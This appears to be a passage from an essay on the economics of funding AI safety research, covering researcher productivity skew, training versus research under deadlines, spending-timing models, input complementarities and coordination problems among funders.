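Researchers differ in output far more than hours of oven time do. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) reports that the most productive 1% of Polish scientists produced about 10% of the country's research over three decades, and the most productive 10% produced about half. The average scientist in the top 1% therefore produced about as much as 18 average scientists in the bottom 90%. Kwiek had earlier found that the top 10% of scientists produced about half of all publications in 11 European countries.

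Scientific output is often said to follow a *power law*, a distribution in which a few people produce far more than everyone else. Kwiek and Roszka (2024) cite earlier work that makes this claim in *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades*. The Polish figures are less extreme than a simple power law would predict. Under such a law, if the top 10% produced half of the total, the top 1% would produce about a quarter.

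They are still extreme enough to make most calculations about "one more researcher" unreliable. Suppose a funder pays for ten researchers chosen at random from such a field. On average, they produce ten times as much as the average researcher. But there is a 35% chance that none of them comes from the top tenth, and in that case their expected output is only 5.6 times that of the average researcher. A laboratory that hires two people and sees its output double may have found one exceptional researcher, in which case the doubling is a poor guide to what the next two hires would add.

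Publication records also exaggerate the differences between people. Scientists who succeed early get more money, staff and recognition, which help them succeed again. A highly productive scientist who moves to a group with no assistants and little computing power may produce much less there. This process can't explain why young scientists already differ so much, so part of the gap probably comes from the people themselves.

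One response is to count better researchers as more than one unit. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses "quality-adjusted" units of effort, in which an expert's hour counts for more than a novice's. This is reasonable when several ordinary researchers could together do the expert's work, but it fails when no number of them could, as in the earlier comparison between Alec Radford and a crowd of first-year students.

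It is usually better to treat people who can do different things as different inputs, such as "someone who can lead a project" and "someone who can run experiments under supervision". *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (2024) draws on theories in which highly productive scientists tend to remain so, which means a funder can learn something from a track record. Track records don't help much with newcomers, who make up a large share of a young field.

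### Inputs that produce other inputs

Seniors can also train new seniors, which the single-year example left out. Suppose a senior can spend this year either doing research worth 3 or training two juniors. Next year, the senior does research worth 3 either way, and each trained junior adds another 2.

| | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research first | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Train first | 0 | 7 | 7 |

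Training is the better choice if next year's research will still be useful. But suppose there is a deadline, such as a company's decision about how to release a powerful AI system, and a chance p that it comes before next year's research can influence it. The two plans are then worth

research first: 3 + 3(1 − p)

train first: 7(1 − p)

Training first is better only if 4(1 − p) is greater than 3, that is, if p is below 25%. When p is 50%, research first is worth 4.5 and training first is worth 3.5.

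A longer period favours training. If the trained juniors keep adding 4 a year between them, and the chance of the deadline arriving is the same every year, training remains the better choice unless that chance is above 57%. The value of a supervisor can therefore depend as much on how soon the deadline comes and how long trained juniors keep working as on anything salaries or vacancies could show.

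Economists can handle this by treating a senior this year and a senior next year as different inputs with different shadow prices, but nobody knows the deadline. The choice may also be less sharp than in the example, because juniors often learn by helping with real projects. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that work aimed at an early deadline also builds a research community, which can move on to other problems if the deadline turns out to be later.

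### Saving, spending and recruiting

Two models apply the same reasoning to a whole movement over many years. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) describes a movement that can use its people and money for direct work or recruiting, and can invest money for later. Some people leave each year, wages rise with the wider economy, and each additional unit of direct work does less good than the last. In some versions, people can also earn to give or the movement can hire outsiders.

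The main results apply to a "patient" movement, for which

δ < r − γη

Here r is the return on investments, γ is the growth of labour productivity, and η measures how quickly the returns to direct work diminish. The discount rate, δ, combines any preference for doing good sooner with the yearly risk of losing the money, drifting from the movement's values or suffering a catastrophe.

In the long run, a patient movement's money keeps growing, but the number of people in it levels off. People become scarce relative to money, so earning to give stops being worthwhile. Nearly all spending then goes to either recruiting or direct work, whichever can more easily use money in place of people. Sempere and Trammell call the case where it goes to recruiting "Ponzi-esque".

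The levelling-off depends on the assumptions that recruiting gets much harder as the movement grows and that money can't fully make up for this. If money could always attract another person, the movement could grow forever. One reader objected that money can leave a movement just as people do, for example when donors lose interest. Allowing for this lowers r, which makes the movement less likely to count as patient.

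AI safety probably doesn't count as patient. With r at 6%, γ at 2% and η at 1, δ must be below 4%. The median forecast at the February 2026 summit gave an even chance of AI that can do most jobs by 2033, or roughly 9% a year. If such AI would make most of today's investments in the field useless, δ is more than twice the limit. The model also treats everyone in the movement as identical and leaves out research that would make later work more effective.

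The model changed Trammell's mind about earning to give. In 2020, Trammell had argued that the ratio of money to people would fluctuate, so it made sense to keep earning and invest the money until funding was scarce again. The model was a reason to expect money to become relatively plentiful in the long run instead. But FTX collapsed about a year after the post, so anyone who had saved money for a shortage soon had good uses for it.

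Cook and Corlouer ask how quickly to spend money on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. They assume one funder controls all the money, about $4 billion, and spends it on research or on influence over AI developers. A CES function combines the accumulated research and influence into a single measure of how prepared the world is. As preparation increases, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later.

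The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year between 2022 and 2030. Each date is the point at which the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50%.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The ranges reflect different figures that Cook and Corlouer give for the same case in different places. They estimate that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. If AGI is near, the funder should spend quickly. If AGI is far off and the problem is hard, early spending may not buy enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve, so letting the money grow can be better.

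The exact percentages deserve little confidence. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a rival model in which the best rate never exceeds 5%, even if AGI comes early.

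Another weakness of the main model is that it lets unspent money grow but leaves out the risk of losing it, which is a strong reason to spend sooner. FTX's collapse the month after the post came out exposed this weakness, because Cook and Corlouer had estimated that Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half of the movement's money.

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the choice between training and research. The funder has a stock of people, skills and trust that grows if left alone, and can use it up in a "crunch" of work that is useful immediately but soon goes out of date. The funder should use 5–10% of the stock a year if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, but no more than about 3% if it doesn't reach that chance until 2040 or later.

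In every case in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the greatest effort comes after the most likely year for AGI. This isn't absurd, though one reader wondered whether it was a reason to reject the model. The forecasts have a long tail, so the chance that AGI has already arrived by the most likely year is still below half, and a fast-growing field may achieve much more by waiting a little longer. But the plan does badly if growth stops early, and the people harmed by a late start would not be able to try again.

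### Shortages that small changes miss

Suppose a field's output equals its number of researchers or its number of units of computing power, whichever is smaller, and it has 100 of each. Adding only a researcher or only a unit of computing power leaves output at 100, but adding one of each raises it to 101. Someone who tested the two inputs separately would wrongly conclude that neither was scarce.

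Two checks would reveal the problem: neither input is left unused, and losing one unit of either lowers output to 99. Raising output requires buying both inputs together, so the donor should compare the extra output with their combined price. If the researcher costs $200,000 and the computing power costs $50,000, one more unit of output costs $250,000.

Thresholds are a bigger problem for the framework. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, explains the usual assumption that a charity's first $500,000 does more good than a later $500,000. The opposite is true of the earlier laboratory, which can't produce anything until it has six seniors. Suppose it also needs a head of operations and $3 million for computing power, but has five seniors, $2 million and no head of operations. Filling one or two of these gaps would achieve nothing, while filling all three would let the laboratory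 start work.

This is also a problem for growth diagnostics, which ranks shortages by what easing each one slightly would achieve. The eight AI safety inputs listed at the start form 28 pairs and 255 combinations of any size. Nobody can test them all, but a funder can ask the people behind a specific project what they would need to get started, and then work out what all of it would cost. A founder does something similar when putting together a team, a budget and a plan, which may be why good founders are so valuable.

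Randomly assigning grantmakers, as suggested earlier, could miss a shortage of two inputs at once. If the neglected research areas also lacked founders, Coefficient Giving might see no effect and wrongly conclude that grantmakers weren't scarce. It would learn more by giving some areas a grantmaker, some a recruited founder, some both and some neither. With only a handful of areas, though, the results could easily be due to chance.

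Large thresholds are less of a problem when nobody knows exactly where they are. Suppose a field needs some minimum number of people to solve a problem, and every number from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Each of the first 100 people then has a 1% chance of being the one who brings the field to that minimum, so each adds the same expected value. This reasoning doesn't apply to the laboratory above, which knows exactly what it is missing.

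Cook and Corlouer's figures show a similar smoothing. In their model, the discounted chance of success is 0.09 with a tenth of the assumed $4 billion, 0.22 with half, 0.32 with all of it and 0.67 with ten times as much, so the gain per dollar falls at every step. Success follows an S-shaped curve, which by itself might mean that a small fund achieves very little per dollar. The uncertain date of AGI and the diminishing returns to each year's spending probably smooth out this threshold.

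### When the missing input is an idea

A field may have people, money and computing power but no problem its researchers can make progress on. Good problems have no wage, job vacancies or budget line that could show a shortage. They also differ from other inputs in that any number of people can use the same problem at once.

In the earlier example of a field with 60 seniors, suppose someone finds a way to state the field's problems so clearly that each junior needs half as much supervision. Each supervised project now takes an eighth of a senior's time instead of a quarter. The best plan changes to about 218 supervised projects and 33 independent ones, and output rises from 240 to about 316. Without the new idea, the field would have needed 27 more seniors to reach that output.

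Before anyone had the idea, every signal would have correctly indicated a shortage of supervisors. But shadow prices measure the value of having more inputs, and the idea changed how many inputs each project needs. A funder who looked only at the signals would have paid for recruitment and never considered paying someone to clarify the questions.

The signals look different if even the seniors don't know what to work on. In that case:

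- funders have money left over and decide quickly, because most proposals are clearly weak;
- pay rises slowly and there are few vacancies, because leaders don't know what new staff would do;
- leaders would give up little money for another researcher;
- newcomers crowd into the same few topics, and output per person falls;
- when somebody does find a promising problem, many people switch to it at once.

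A shortage of founders could produce several of the same signals as a shortage of good problems. To tell the two apart, a funder could publish ten well-posed problems and offer funding for work on them. If strong groups applied within weeks, the field had probably been short of good problems. If nobody suitable applied, it probably lacked people to lead the work.

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind comes close to this test. It advertises "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which suggests that the funder thinks it knows the problems and needs people to take them on. But people can agree that a problem is critical without knowing how to solve it. If Project Tailwind attracts few good applicants, the reason could be a lack of founders, workable approaches or both.

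Good ideas may also exist but go unused. Braun argues that jobs and funding favour unambitious research, and wishes the typical AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems. But Buck suggests that the ambitious mood around mechanistic interpretability made the research worse. If Braun is right, a funder could get better ideas by changing what it rewards, such as by offering longer grants that don't depend on early results. This would be cheap to try with a few researchers, though it could take years to learn whether it worked.

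More money may help little if progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that the funder should spend faster than usual in this case. They left the explanation for later work, so the result is a weak reason to spend more on a field short of ideas.

### Many funders and no planner

Each funder has its own aims and funding bar, so the same person can have a different shadow price for each funder. Both timing models leave this out because they assume that a single decision-maker allocates all of a movement's money.

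Suppose another supervisor would add 4 units to technical safety research. One funder's next-best grants produce 10 units per $1 million, so it should pay up to $0.4 million for the supervisor. Another funder's next-best grants produce only 5 units per $1 million, so it should pay up to $0.8 million. If the supervisor costs $0.6 million, the first funder should refuse and the second should agree. Both decisions would be right, though an outsider who saw only the refusal might think the supervisor wasn't worth the money to either funder.

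The difference can be larger when funders' aims differ. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. That programme would gain little from someone who could supervise research on model internals, but might gain a lot from an expert on Korean chip policy. Even Coefficient Giving has more than one aim. It is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and Stan reports that about half of this is a one-off allocation to global health charities.

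Funders who want the same things can also hinder each other. According to Lightcone Commons, the platform where several funders share applications, investors want to be first into a good company, whereas donors would rather be last. If someone else pays for a project that a donor also likes, the donor can spend the money on something only they care about.

Suppose two funders have $1 million each. A joint project costs $1 million and is worth 5 to each funder. Each funder also has its own preferred project, which costs $1 million and is worth 3 to that funder and nothing to the other.

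| What the funders do | Value to the first funder | Value to the second funder |
|---|---|---|
| The first pays for the joint project | 5 | 8 |
| The second pays for the joint project | 8 | 5 |
| Each waits for the other, then pays for its favourite | 3 | 3 |
| They split the cost and half-fund their favourites | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If two funders each wait for the other to support an excellent project, it goes unfunded even though either could afford it. The funders need an agreement. More money or grantmakers would not necessarily help, although the problem would look like a shortage of one or the other.

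Funders can often reach an agreement by talking. According to Stan, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving says its areas of interest overlap substantially with those of the OpenAI Foundation, and that the two compare notes. Lightcone Commons offers a more formal solution: funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each gives in that round. A funder who gives less through the platform pays a smaller share of every joint project, so funders still have some reason to hold back.

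The framework still works for each funder separately. A funder can value a supervisor or another $1 million by their own aims and take what other funders will do as given, much as the baker does with the neighbour's price for oven time.
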